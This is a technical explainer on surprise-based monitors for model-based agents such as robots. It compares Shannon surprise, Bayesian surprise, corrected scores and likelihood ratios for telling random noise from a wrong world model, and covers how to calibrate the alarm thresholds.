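# Surprise alarms in model-based agents: telling random noise from a wrong model

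## What a surprise alarm is and what it should detect

A surprise alarm is a monitor for an agent that acts on predictions, such as a robot, a driving system or a game-playing program. The agent predicts what an action will lead to, acts, and compares the outcome with the prediction. When the mismatch passes a threshold, the alarm goes off, and the agent stops, switches to a simpler and safer controller, or asks a person for help. The agent's plans depend on its predictions, so it should stop relying on those plans when the predictions begin to fail.

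Designers can measure the mismatch between forecasts and outcomes, but they care about whether the model behind the forecasts is wrong. Mismatch is an unreliable sign of this, because a correct model of a random world will regularly assign low probability to outcomes that occur, and a wrong model can go a long time without doing so.

### The monitoring loop

The agent's forecasts come from its world model. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described it as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. The forecast is usually a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the situation and the action.

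Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house with four rooms, where the kitchen floor is slippery and the other floors are dry. When the robot tries to roll forward one metre, it either arrives or slips and falls short. It slips on 50% of its moves on a slippery floor and on 2% of its moves on a dry one. A robot that knows the kitchen is the slippery room has a single, complete world model. Its predictive distribution gives a slip a probability of 50% in the kitchen and 2% in any other room.

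A robot new to the house knows that exactly one room is slippery but not which, so it holds four candidate models, one for each room. These candidates form its model set. It starts by giving each a probability of one quarter, then uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities on new evidence as it drives around. The literature calls these probabilities the agent's beliefs. To forecast a move, the robot averages the candidates' forecasts, weighting each by its current probability. For its first move in the kitchen, it forecasts a chance of slipping of ¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 0.02 = 0.14.

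One turn of the monitoring loop then runs as follows.

1. The agent takes from its world model a predictive distribution for each action it is considering.
2. It picks the action whose predicted results suit its goal best, and carries it out.
3. It records what happened and computes a surprise score.
4. It compares the score, often averaged over several recent steps, with a threshold that the designer chose beforehand.
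5. If the score is above the threshold, the agent stops, falls back or asks for help. Otherwise it carries on, and it may use the observation to improve its model.

Unlike a novelty detector, a surprise alarm needs a predictor. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) write in *Novelty or Surprise?* that a system detects novelty by searching its memory for anything like the present observation, whereas surprise comes from comparing an observation with an expectation. A robot that has slipped a hundred times in the kitchen may still have good reason to be surprised by a slip in the bedroom, if it did not expect one there.

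### Three causes of an unlikely observation

Suppose the robot slips. There are three quite different reasons why that might have happened against the odds.

A surprising outcome may be noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data of the same kind would not remove. A robot that knows all about the kitchen floor will still slip on half its moves there, and more driving will not help it predict which ones. A purer case is the card game in a brain-imaging experiment by Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020), *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*. Players bet on whether the second card drawn from a deck of ten would be higher or lower than the first. They could work out the odds exactly, but a bet with a one-in-nine chance would still occasionally win.

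It may be epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance about which model is right, which more data would reduce. The new robot assigns a low probability to a slip in the kitchen mainly because it does not yet know which room is slippery.

It may also be model failure, which statisticians call misspecification. The true behaviour of the world then differs from every model the agent has. Suppose a burst pipe wets the study as well as the kitchen. Each of the robot's four candidates has exactly one slippery room, so none describes the house any longer, and more driving can only shift probability among wrong candidates.

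The slip looks the same in all three cases. People face this ambiguity too. In the task in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, subjects had to infer whether shapes or tones currently predicted a win or a loss of money. The cue that mattered was valid 90% of the time, and the rule about which cue mattered switched five or six times in a session of 60 trials. Chance alone would therefore produce about six misleading outcomes in a session, roughly as many as there were real switches. The experimenters had told the subjects to expect switches, so after each one the subjects didn't know the current rule for a while, but their overall picture of the task was still true. If they had believed the rule was permanent, the same switch would have been a model failure. A change in the world is therefore a model failure only if the agent's model set doesn't allow for it.

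A formula from statistics runs nearly parallel to the three causes. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use it to discuss agents that explore out of curiosity:

expected squared prediction error = noise + squared bias + variance

Noise is the scatter of the true outcomes around their own average. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of data, and it corresponds roughly to ignorance. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true average. It corresponds only loosely to model failure, since a model that is still learning can also be biased. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that the agent observes only the total of the three, which can be large when the variance is small. This is a problem both for a curious agent, which wants to find the variance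 because it can learn something there, and for a designer who wants to find the bias in order to catch a failing model.

A surprise alarm should detect model failure. The model already accounts for noise. A robot that expects to slip on half its moves in the kitchen can drive slowly there and keep away from the cellar stairs, and a slip gives it no reason to distrust that plan. Ignorance is less clear-cut, because an agent that does not know which room is slippery may do better to ask than to experiment. But it can detect this ignorance from the spread of its beliefs before it moves, without waiting for a surprise. Model failure is not represented in any of the agent's models, so the agent has to detect it from what happens.

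### Two measures of surprise

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 ways to turn an observation into a surprise score. Two of them matter most for alarms.

Shannon surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation that came:

Shannon surprise = −log₂ p(o | s, a)

Here o is the observation, s the situation and a the action. Surprise measures how improbable the observation was according to the model. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The new robot's first slip in the kitchen had probability 0.14 and scores 2.84 bits. The card that comes up one time in nine scores 3.17 bits. Machine-learning papers usually call this quantity the negative log-likelihood. When the model's probabilities are correct, its average over the outcomes of a source is the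 source's entropy.

Many systems track prediction error instead of Shannon surprise, but the two are often equivalent. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that when the predictive distribution is a bell curve with the same fixed spread in every direction, squared error and Shannon surprise rank observations in the same order.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs over its models:

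Bayesian surprise = sum over all models M of P(M | o) × log₂ [ P(M | o) / P(M) ]

P(M) is the agent's belief in model M before the observation, and P(M | o) is its belief afterwards. The sum measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs about which model is right. It is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. After the first slip in the kitchen, the new robot's belief in the kitchen model rises from 25% to about 89% and its belief in each of the others falls below 4%, which gives 1.34 bits.

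The direction of the comparison varies between papers. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) averages over the old beliefs, which would give 1.65 bits for the same slip. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi) averages over the new beliefs, as the formula above does. The choice changes the numbers, but both versions are zero exactly when the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged.

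*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus the surprise that the observation still carries, on average, under the updated beliefs. The robot's first slip has 2.84 bits of Shannon surprise. Of these, 1.34 bits are Bayesian surprise, which measures what the slip revealed about the house, and the other 1.50 bits are the surprise that remains after the robot updates its beliefs. Once the robot is certain about the kitchen, a slip there has one bit of Shannon surprise and no Bayesian surprise.

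The measures also differ in what they require of the agent. Shannon surprise needs one number from the predictive distribution. Bayesian surprise requires the agent to hold a full set of beliefs and update them before computing the score. An agent with a single fixed model has no beliefs to update, so its Bayesian surprise is always zero.

Researchers disagree about which of the two should be called surprise. Itti and Baldi (2009), in the journal version of *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, hold that data are surprising only if they substantially affect an observer's beliefs, however rare they are. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff reply that a rare event is arguably always relevant, and they distinguish surprise as an alarm signal from surprise as a gain in information. For the design of a monitor, the name matters little compared with how often each score leads to the wrong decision.

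### False alarms and misses

A monitor gives a false alarm if it fires when the model is right, and a miss occurs if it stays silent when the model is wrong. For an agent with a set of models, "right" means that some model in the set matches the world. An alarm caused by the agent not yet knowing which model matches is therefore false, though a designer who wants the agent to ask for help while it is still learning might find it useful.

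If the robot that knows its floors uses an alarm threshold of 5 bits of Shannon surprise, its monitor will make both errors. A slip on a dry floor has probability 0.02 and scores 5.64 bits, so the monitor fires about once in fifty moves even though the model is correct, and the owner will soon switch it off. In the kitchen, where the model gives arriving and slipping equal probability, both score exactly one bit. If spilled oil made the robot slip every time, each slip would still score one bit, and the monitor would miss the change. A monitor based on Bayesian surprise would not fire on the dry floor, because this robot's beliefs have settled, but it would miss any mistake that all the candidate models share.

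### Where the measures came from

Claude Shannon published the information theory behind Shannon surprise in 1948 to analyse the transmission of messages. The word "surprisal" for the score of a single outcome comes from Tribus, in 1961. Baldi argued that Shannon's measure leaves out what data mean to a particular observer. His example was the "snow" on an untuned television screen. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so it carries a very large amount of Shannon information, yet snow is boring to watch. Baldi's measure instead depends on how much the data change the observer's beliefs. When the snow first appears, it changes the viewer's beliefs sharply because it may mean a storm or a broken set, but after a few seconds the viewer expects snow and further frames change nothing.

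Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* that how surprising the snow is depends on the level of description. If the question is which channel is on, snow soon becomes the most expected outcome, but the individual pixels stay as unpredictable as ever. This dependence applies to any monitor, so a designer who builds an alarm on camera images has to choose a level, deliberately or not.

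Itti and Baldi tested Bayesian surprise on people watching video clips and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. This is evidence about what draws attention, but it leaves open whether an observer can use the same signal to detect a wrong model.

Schmidhuber instead studied agents that seek surprise. His earlier scheme rewarded the agent whenever its world model's expectations failed to match reality, so that it would explore whatever it could not yet predict. By 1991 he had recognized that in a partly random environment such an agent keeps returning to the parts that nobody can predict, which later writers call the noisy-TV problem. His remedy was to reward improvement in the reliability of the predictions instead of the errors themselves, using a second module that estimates how far the agent can trust its world model. Barto and colleagues note that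 Schmidhuber's group also proposed, as a reward for learning, the quantity that Itti and Baldi later named Bayesian surprise. The same score can thus lead a curious agent to approach and a cautious one to stop.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on surprise alarms comes from calculation and proof, from experiments with agents in simulated worlds and games, and from studies of people, road vehicles and robots. Given a world and a model, one can calculate how often an alarm will fire. The result holds for every agent that meets the assumptions, but it doesn't show how often real agents meet them. In simulated worlds and games, the experimenter decides whether the model is wrong and can therefore count false alarms and misses directly, though these worlds are much simpler than the real one. Studies of people, road vehicles and robots come closest to the conditions in which alarms would be used.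 They are also the hardest to interpret, because outside the laboratory often nobody knows for certain whether an odd observation was due to chance or a wrong model.

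## Why an unlikely observation need not mean a wrong model

The robot with the 5-bit alarm gave false alarms on dry floors and missed the spilled oil in the kitchen. A better threshold would not fix both problems, because average Shannon surprise is the sum of the noise in the world and the error in the model, and the sum alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Noise and model error add up

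Write p(o) for the true probability of an outcome o in some situation, and q(o) for the probability that the model gives it. When o occurs, its surprise is −log₂ q(o). Outcomes occur with their true probabilities, so the long-run average is

average surprise = sum over outcomes o of p(o) × [−log₂ q(o)]

Adding and subtracting log₂ p(o) splits the surprise of each outcome into two parts:

−log₂ q(o) = −log₂ p(o) + log₂ [ p(o) / q(o) ]

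The first part is the surprise that the outcome would have had under the true probabilities. The second part is the difference that the model's mistake makes. The long-run average of the first part is the entropy of the true outcomes, H(p), and that of the second is the KL divergence from the truth to the model:

average surprise = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Since the KL divergence is never negative, entropy is a noise floor, the lowest average surprise that any model can reach in that situation.

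Suppose an agent throws a fair eight-sided die, and its model gives each face a probability of one eighth. Every throw has a surprise of 3 bits, all of which is entropy, and the model error is zero. The agent also uses a switch that its model gives a 99% chance of working. The switch has worn out and now works 90% of the time. A success has a surprise of 0.01 bits and a failure 6.64 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 6.64, or about 0.68 bits. The entropy of a 90/10 outcome is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.21 bits of model error.

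An alarm that fires when average surprise passes 1 bit will fire on the die and miss the switch. At 0.5 bits it would fire on both, and at 4 bits on neither. No threshold catches only the switch, because the correct model of the die has a higher average surprise than the wrong model of the switch. Averaging over fewer steps helps a little, since one failure of the switch scores far above 1 bit, but a 1-bit alarm on single outcomes would also fire on every throw of the die. With averages over 100 tries, the worn switch must fail at least 15 times to set off the 1-bit alarm, which happens in about 7% of runs.

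The average surprise in the kitchen is still one bit after the oil spill, but all of it now comes from model error instead of entropy.

### Models that assume too much noise

A model can also be wrong in a way that lowers the surprise. Suppose the distance a robot rolls scatters around its target with a standard deviation of 1 cm, while its model assumes 2 cm. Both follow a bell curve, the normal distribution. For a continuous quantity, q is a probability density, and the arithmetic is easier with natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (1.44 bits). For a normal model with standard deviation σ,

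surprise = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (error)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 2 the first term is 1.61. The true squared error averages 1, so the second term averages 0.125 and the total averages 1.74 nats. If the model were right, the squared error would average 4 and the total would average 2.11 nats, the model's own entropy. The true entropy is only 1.42 nats, so the model error adds 0.32 nats a move, but the robot's average surprise is still lower than its designer expects.

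A one-sided alarm, which fires only when surprise is too high, needs a threshold above 2.11 nats, and the long-run average surprise stays below that. An alarm on single moves also rarely fires. If the designer sets the threshold so that the model predicts 1% of moves will exceed it, the robot has to miss its target by more than 5.15 cm to set off the alarm, which actually happens about once in four million moves.

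A forecast that is too wide can hide other mistakes. If the same robot also begins to overshoot by 1.5 cm on average, which is more than the true scatter of its moves, the surprise rises only to 2.02 nats. That is still below the expected level, so the alarm would not go off.

### Generative models and unfamiliar images

Researchers found this effect on a large scale in generative models, neural networks that learn the probability distribution of a collection of images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model, trained on familiar images, could detect unfamiliar ones by giving them a low probability density, or likelihood. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN set.

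The house numbers had the higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues reported surprise in bits per dimension, which is the surprise of an image divided by the number of colour values in it, here 3,072. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Plain images of a single colour had the lowest surprise, at 0.589. The result also held for two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow changed almost nothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles the higher likelihood.

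In the same paper, a Glow model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new ones. Average surprise cannot fall below entropy, so the entropy of house numbers is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension. The model trained on animals and vehicles therefore has an error of at least 0.33 bits per dimension on house numbers, or about 1,000 bits per image. Its total surprise was still lower on house numbers than on familiar photographs, because house numbers are much simpler.

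Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of the data. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but less variance, so they "sit inside" the familiar distribution, much as the robot's 1 cm scatter sits inside a 2 cm forecast. Moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The fault also occurs without deep networks. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted an ordinary multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to pick out house numbers. The AUROC was 0.02, meaning that in nearly every pair of one photograph and one house number, the house number had the higher likelihood.

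Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the finding with the entropy-plus-KL identity. If the familiar data have much more entropy than the foreign data, the foreign data can have higher average likelihood even under a perfect model of the familiar data. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also noted that if house numbers never occur among the familiar photographs, a perfect model would give them zero probability and therefore infinite surprise. The measured surprise is low, so imperfections in the trained models must be part of the cause. The entropy term explains why a finite model error can stay hidden, but not why the error is finite.

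More recently, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding random noise to the house numbers but not to the familiar images. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 by about half the strongest level they tried. The entropy account predicts this, but noise also makes the house numbers less like the training images, so the experiment does not completely separate the two terms. Their detection method adds more noise to a test image the less it resembles stored familiar ones. It worked about as well when they scored only the noise, so the resemblance seems to supply most of the information.

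An agent's observations can become easier to predict because something has gone wrong. If a robot's camera fogs over, its frames become nearly uniform, and a model like those above would probably score them as less surprising than clear frames.

### Checking for too little surprise

An alarm can look for surprise that is too low as well as too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, based such a test on the typical set, the set of outcomes whose surprise is close to the model's entropy. A random draw from a distribution with many dimensions almost always lands there, and seldom at the point of highest density. For a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions the densest point is the centre, but random draws fall about 55 standard deviations away from it. The test accepts a batch of observations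 if

| average surprise of the batch − H(q) | ≤ ε

where H(q) is the entropy of the model. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H(q) from the average surprise of the training images. They set the tolerance ε by drawing many random batches from familiar images that they had kept out of training.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while it flagged about 1% of familiar batches. It did badly when the familiar and foreign data had the same surprise under the model. With PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, no better than random guessing at that tolerance. Nalisnick and colleagues state that, in general, the test has no power when the typical set of the foreign data lies inside that of the model. This is more likely when the model has higher entropy, because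 its typical set is larger. Even a two-sided alarm is therefore bad at detecting failure when the model assumes too much noise.

An agent may have to judge a single observation, which is harder. Wang and colleagues compared one-sided and two-sided tests on single images, using a strong generative model of CIFAR-10. Switching to the two-sided test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69. For celebrity faces, which have higher surprise under the model than CIFAR-10 images do, it lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77, because a test that also checks for unusually low surprise has less power to detect unusually high surprise.

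### Surprise minus entropy, and its running sum

The typicality test compares a batch of images with one fixed entropy. An agent makes a new forecast at every step, some of them sharp and others vague, so it needs a baseline that moves with the forecast. The natural score is

corrected surprise = −log q(o) − H(q)

where q is the forecast for that step. If the model is right, the score averages zero in every situation, however noisy. The die now scores 3 − 3 = 0 bits on each throw. The model of the switch has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the worn switch averages 0.68 − 0.08 = 0.60 bits. A threshold at 0.3 bits separates the two, which no threshold on raw surprise could do. The correction also allows for noise that differs between situations, a problem for any single threshold on raw surprise.

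A designer still has to know how far a sum of such scores can drift by chance. Two statisticians, Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid, worked this out in 1993 for forecasters who issue a probability for one event after another. Their statistic divides the total corrected surprise by the spread that the model itself implies:

Z = (sum of surprise − sum of entropies) / √(sum of variances)

Each step's variance is the variance of its surprise, calculated from the forecast. If the model is right, each corrected score has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so the sum does not tend to rise or fall. As the sum of variances grows without limit, Z approaches a standard normal distribution. The steps need not be independent, and the forecasts may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, so Z suits an agent that keeps learning as it acts.

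Statisticians use this method in practice. *Computational aspects of DNA mixture analysis* (2013) uses it to check a model of samples that contain DNA from several people. The model predicts whether a peak will appear in the laboratory trace for each genetic variant. The running score rises whenever the less likely result occurs, and a curve above it marks the limit that a correct model should seldom cross. Analysts can draw one plot under the prosecution's hypothesis about who contributed DNA and another under the defence's. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019) describes related monitors for networks of linked variables, with one score for the whole network and separate scores for single variables. An agent could use separate scores to find which part of its model is failing.

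For the switch, success and failure each have only one surprise value, so Z is the number of failures minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the number of failures. In 100 tries, the model predicts one failure and the worn switch fails about ten times, so Z is about 9. A value above 2 would be unusual for a correct model.

The normal approximation behind these limits is poor when failures are rare. Over 100 tries of a working switch, for example, a limit that should give 5% false alarms gives 8%. The limits are also valid only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. An agent that checks Z after every step has many chances to cross one by luck, and if it runs long enough, a correct model is certain to cross any fixed limit. Newer sequential tests, based on quantities called e-values, control the rate of false alarms however often the user checks.

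### Residual Information

Residual Information subtracts a different baseline, the surprise of the outcome that the model considers likeliest. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, proposed it at Waymo, a company that runs driverless cars, to detect surprising behaviour by other road users. For an outcome o,

Residual Information = log [ highest probability of any outcome / q(o) ]

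Residual Information is zero when the likeliest outcome occurs, and positive otherwise. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues had two objections to Shannon surprise. Even the likeliest outcome scores above zero, which conflicts with an earlier study in which people reported no surprise at the most expected event. And if the forecast is continuous, as for the position of a car, the road has to be divided into bins to give each outcome a probability. Suppose the forecast for a car's position is normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the car turns up exactly at the likeliest point. Its Shannon surprise is 4.65 bits with bins of 10 cm and 7.97 bits with bins of 1 cm, and it grows without limit as the bins shrink. Residual Information uses a ratio of probabilities, so the bin width cancels and the car scores zero.

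This score works well for the die and the switch. Every throw of the die scores zero, because no face is more likely than another. The switch scores zero when it works and 6.63 bits when it fails. A worn switch fails more often, so it averages 0.66 bits, compared with 0.07 for a sound one.

The baseline differs from entropy, though, so a correct model's average score isn't generally zero. Suppose a correct model gives one outcome a probability of 10% and each of 900 others 0.1%. Nine times out of ten, one of the 900 occurs and scores log₂(0.1/0.001) = 6.64 bits, the same as a failure of the switch. An alarm that treats 6 bits as serious would therefore fire on nine observations in ten even though the model is correct. This fault is less serious for Dinparastdjadid and colleagues, who wanted to mark behaviour that a road user would not expect and tested the measure on recordings of real traffic.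 A monitor for model failure, however, has to determine whether the model is wrong.

When forecasts are normal distributions, the two corrections always differ by half a nat. If z is the error divided by the forecast standard deviation, corrected surprise is ½(z² − 1) nats and Residual Information is ½z² nats. They therefore rank observations identically and miss the same kinds of model error.

### Wrong models that the corrected scores miss

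The table gives long-run averages for the earlier examples and two new cases. In the first new case, the die is now loaded and always shows a five, but the model still gives every face a probability of one eighth. In the second, the robot's model forecasts errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, but the robot now overshoots by 0.8 cm on average and its moves scatter less, with a variance of 0.36 cm². Values for the die and switch are in bits, and the rest are in nats.

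| Case | Model error (KL) | Shannon surprise | Surprise minus entropy | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die, model right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Die always shows five | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch works 99%, model right | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Switch works 90%, model assumes 99% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Scatter 1 cm, model assumes 2 cm | 0.32 | 1.74 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Scatter 1 cm, model right | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.50 |
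| Overshoot 0.8 cm, variance 0.36, model assumes 0 and 1 | 0.51 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.50 |

The repairs work in the switch example, and a two-sided version would also detect the forecast that is too wide. For the loaded die and the overshooting robot, every score in the table has the same average as it would if the model were correct.

The loaded die goes undetected for the same reason as the oil in the kitchen. The model gives every outcome the same probability, so the score stays the same however many fives come up.

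The overshooting robot is less obvious, since its model is sharp and its outcomes do vary in surprise. With a standard normal model, the corrected score averages

½ × (mean² + variance − 1)

where the mean and variance are those of the true errors. Here that is ½ × (0.64 + 0.36 − 1) = 0. In terms of the identity, the smaller scatter has lowered the true entropy by 0.51 nats while the overshoot and the wrong width have brought in 0.51 nats of model error. That is 0.74 bits a move, more than three times the error in the model of the switch. Any other mix in which the squared mean and the variance add up to 1 would escape in the same way, for instance an overshoot of 0.6 cm with a variance of 0.64.

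The running sum does not help, however long the robot drives. The true errors vary less in size than the model implies, so Z has a standard deviation of about 0.77 instead of the 1 expected under a correct model. A two-sided limit that raises a false alarm 5% of the time with a correct model therefore raises an alarm only about 1% of the time with this wrong one.

After 25 moves, the robot's average error is about 0.8 cm, four times the standard error under the model, so a simple check on the average error would reveal the fault almost at once. Surprise under a normal model depends on the square of the error, so it ignores the sign, which reveals the overshoot. The corrected scores test whether the average surprise matches its expected value under the model, and many wrong models pass that test.

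Wang and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. Suppose the first two errors, in units of the forecast standard deviation, are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2, and the same two values then repeat forever. The squared errors average exactly 1, so the typicality test finds nothing wrong, although the sequence is completely predictable after the second value. They proposed testing whether errors correlate with earlier errors, which detects this sequence at once. On single images, with the same model of CIFAR-10 as before, their test reached an AUROC of 0.97 on faces and 0.83 on house numbers. With a model trained on a larger set of photographs, it reached only 0.62 on house numbers, compared with 0.93 for the two-sided likelihood test. Checking for correlation covers one more kind of error, but a pattern that the chosen check does not cover is still mistaken for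 noise.

### Subtracting the surprise of a second model

The trouble with subtracting the model's own entropy is that the identity contains the entropy of the true outcomes. The two are the same only if the model is right about the noise, which is part of what the alarm is supposed to check. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the typicality test has this weakness, since it allows for the entropy of the training data and takes no account of the entropy of what is coming in. They show that a likelihood ratio avoids it. The method scores each observation under a second, reference model r as well, and subtracts:

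average of (surprise under q − surprise under r) = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r)

Both terms on the left contain the true entropy, so it cancels and nobody has to estimate it. For images, researchers have used various references, including a model trained on millions of unrelated pictures, a model trained on randomly altered copies of the familiar data, and an image compressor such as PNG.

The remaining comparison between two errors depends heavily on the reference. For the overshooting robot, if the reference has mean 1 cm and standard deviation 1 cm, the ratio score averages −0.50 nats when the robot's model is right and +0.30 nats when the robot overshoots, so the fault is clearly visible. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 cm, the score averages −0.32 nats in both cases and does not reveal the fault. Both references are plausible choices, but only the first is close to the robot's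 actual error.

The results on images are also uneven. Wang and colleagues tested a ratio against an image compressor. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.16 for plain likelihood. With the model trained on the larger set of photographs, it reached only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 images, which is worse than guessing. If a designer can predict how the world is likely to change, they can build a reference for that change, and the ratio will then detect it well. The ratio may or may not detect a change that nobody foresaw.

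## How one alarm threshold behaves in quiet and noisy situations

Whichever score the designer uses, they have to choose a threshold above which the alarm fires. Designers usually run the agent in conditions where they trust the model, compute the score at every step, and set the threshold above most of the scores. If 1% of these normal scores are above the threshold, the designer reports a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is an average over all the situations in the normal data, weighted by how often each occurred, so the rate in any one situation can be very different.

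### Pavement and gravel

Suppose a delivery robot predicts its position after each move. It drives on pavement for 90% of its steps, where its prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. It drives on gravel for the other 10%, where the standard deviation is 1 cm. The alarm fires when the error exceeds 1.645 cm in either direction.

With that threshold, a correct model raises a false alarm on 10% of gravel steps. On pavement the threshold is more than 16 times the spread, so false alarms almost never happen. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 1%, and almost all the false alarms come from gravel.

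Now a fault adds 1 cm to every error, which on pavement is ten times the normal spread. The alarm still goes off there only if random noise adds another 0.645 cm, or 6.45 spreads, in the same direction. That happens about six times in 100 billion steps, so the robot can drive on pavement for years without an alarm. On gravel the same fault raises the alarm rate from 10% to 26% of steps, which an overseer would notice only by counting alarms.

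This example uses raw prediction error. If the model also forecasts the right spread for each surface, Shannon surprise does better. A single surprise threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% gives false alarms on about 0.4% of pavement steps and 6% of gravel steps, and it detects the pavement fault immediately. The rates still differ because a wide forecast has higher surprise even when the error is typical. Subtracting the entropy from the surprise makes the rate 1% on both surfaces, but this correction is exact only when the forecasts all have the same shape. For example, with a threshold of 5 bits on surprise minus entropy, the fair die from the previous section never sets off the alarm, while the sound switch sets it off once in a hundred tries.

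### Setting a threshold for each situation

A designer who can tell pavement from gravel can give each its own threshold. Thresholds of 0.258 cm on pavement and 2.576 cm on gravel give a 1% false alarm rate on each surface, and the alarm now detects the 1 cm fault on practically every pavement step. The alarm is less sensitive on gravel, where the old threshold allowed ten times as many false alarms. A fault that shifts the position by 2 cm on gravel used to set off the alarm on 64% of steps and now does so on 28%.

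Separate thresholds also need more data. Conformal calibration, a standard method for choosing thresholds, shows how much. The designer takes n scores from normal steps outside the model's training data and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and α is the false-alarm rate that the designer will accept. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof that this works. If the order of the old and new scores carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands at place k or below is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

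A 1% false-alarm rate requires n to be at least 99, and at n = 99 the threshold is the largest score in the set. With 98 scores, k is 99, so there is no score to use as the threshold and the alarm can never fire. A 0.1% rate requires at least 999 scores. Each situation with its own threshold needs that many scores of its own, so a situation that comes up once in a thousand steps needs about 100,000 steps of normal running for a 1% rate and about a million for 0.1%.

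Even then, the rate is an average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 99 scores, there is a 14% chance that the threshold produces more than 2% false alarms instead of 1%. With 999 scores, that chance is below 1%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a stricter variant in which the designer also limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to too many false alarms.

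### Why conformal calibration guarantees only the average

The proof assumes that the new step is drawn at random from the same mixture of situations as the calibration steps, so it does not cover a step that the robot already knows is on gravel. With plenty of data from both surfaces, conformal calibration at 1% gives the threshold of 1.645 cm, and all its false alarms occur on gravel. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method can make too many errors in one subgroup and too few in another while keeping its overall guarantee.

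Designers of alarms for agents often pool their data in this way. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues sorted the errors from all their calibration steps into one list and took a single threshold from it. They state that the method guarantees a detection rate, but their calibration steps all came from the training environment. Such data contain no faults, so they can only set how often an alarm fires when nothing is wrong. A detection rate follows only if faults produce errors at least as large as normal ones, and a fault that makes the world easier to predict breaks that assumption.

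Ideally the false-alarm rate would be 1% in every situation, however finely the designer describes it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the data, apart from useless ones such as an alarm that never fires. The difficulty is easiest to see when the situation includes a continuous quantity such as speed. No exact speed occurs twice, so the designer has no calibration scores for the robot's current speed. The errors could be a hundred times larger in some narrow band between the recorded speeds, and the data would probably look the same. To guarantee the rate without assumptions, the threshold has to allow for such a band at any speed.

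Weaker guarantees are possible. The designer can divide the situations into a few groups and calibrate each one separately, as with pavement and gravel, and the guarantee then holds on average within each group. Another route is to assume that the scores change smoothly from one situation to the next, so that nearby situations can share data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives the rate at which the error in such a local guarantee shrinks as data accumulate:

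(log n / n)^(s/(2s + d))

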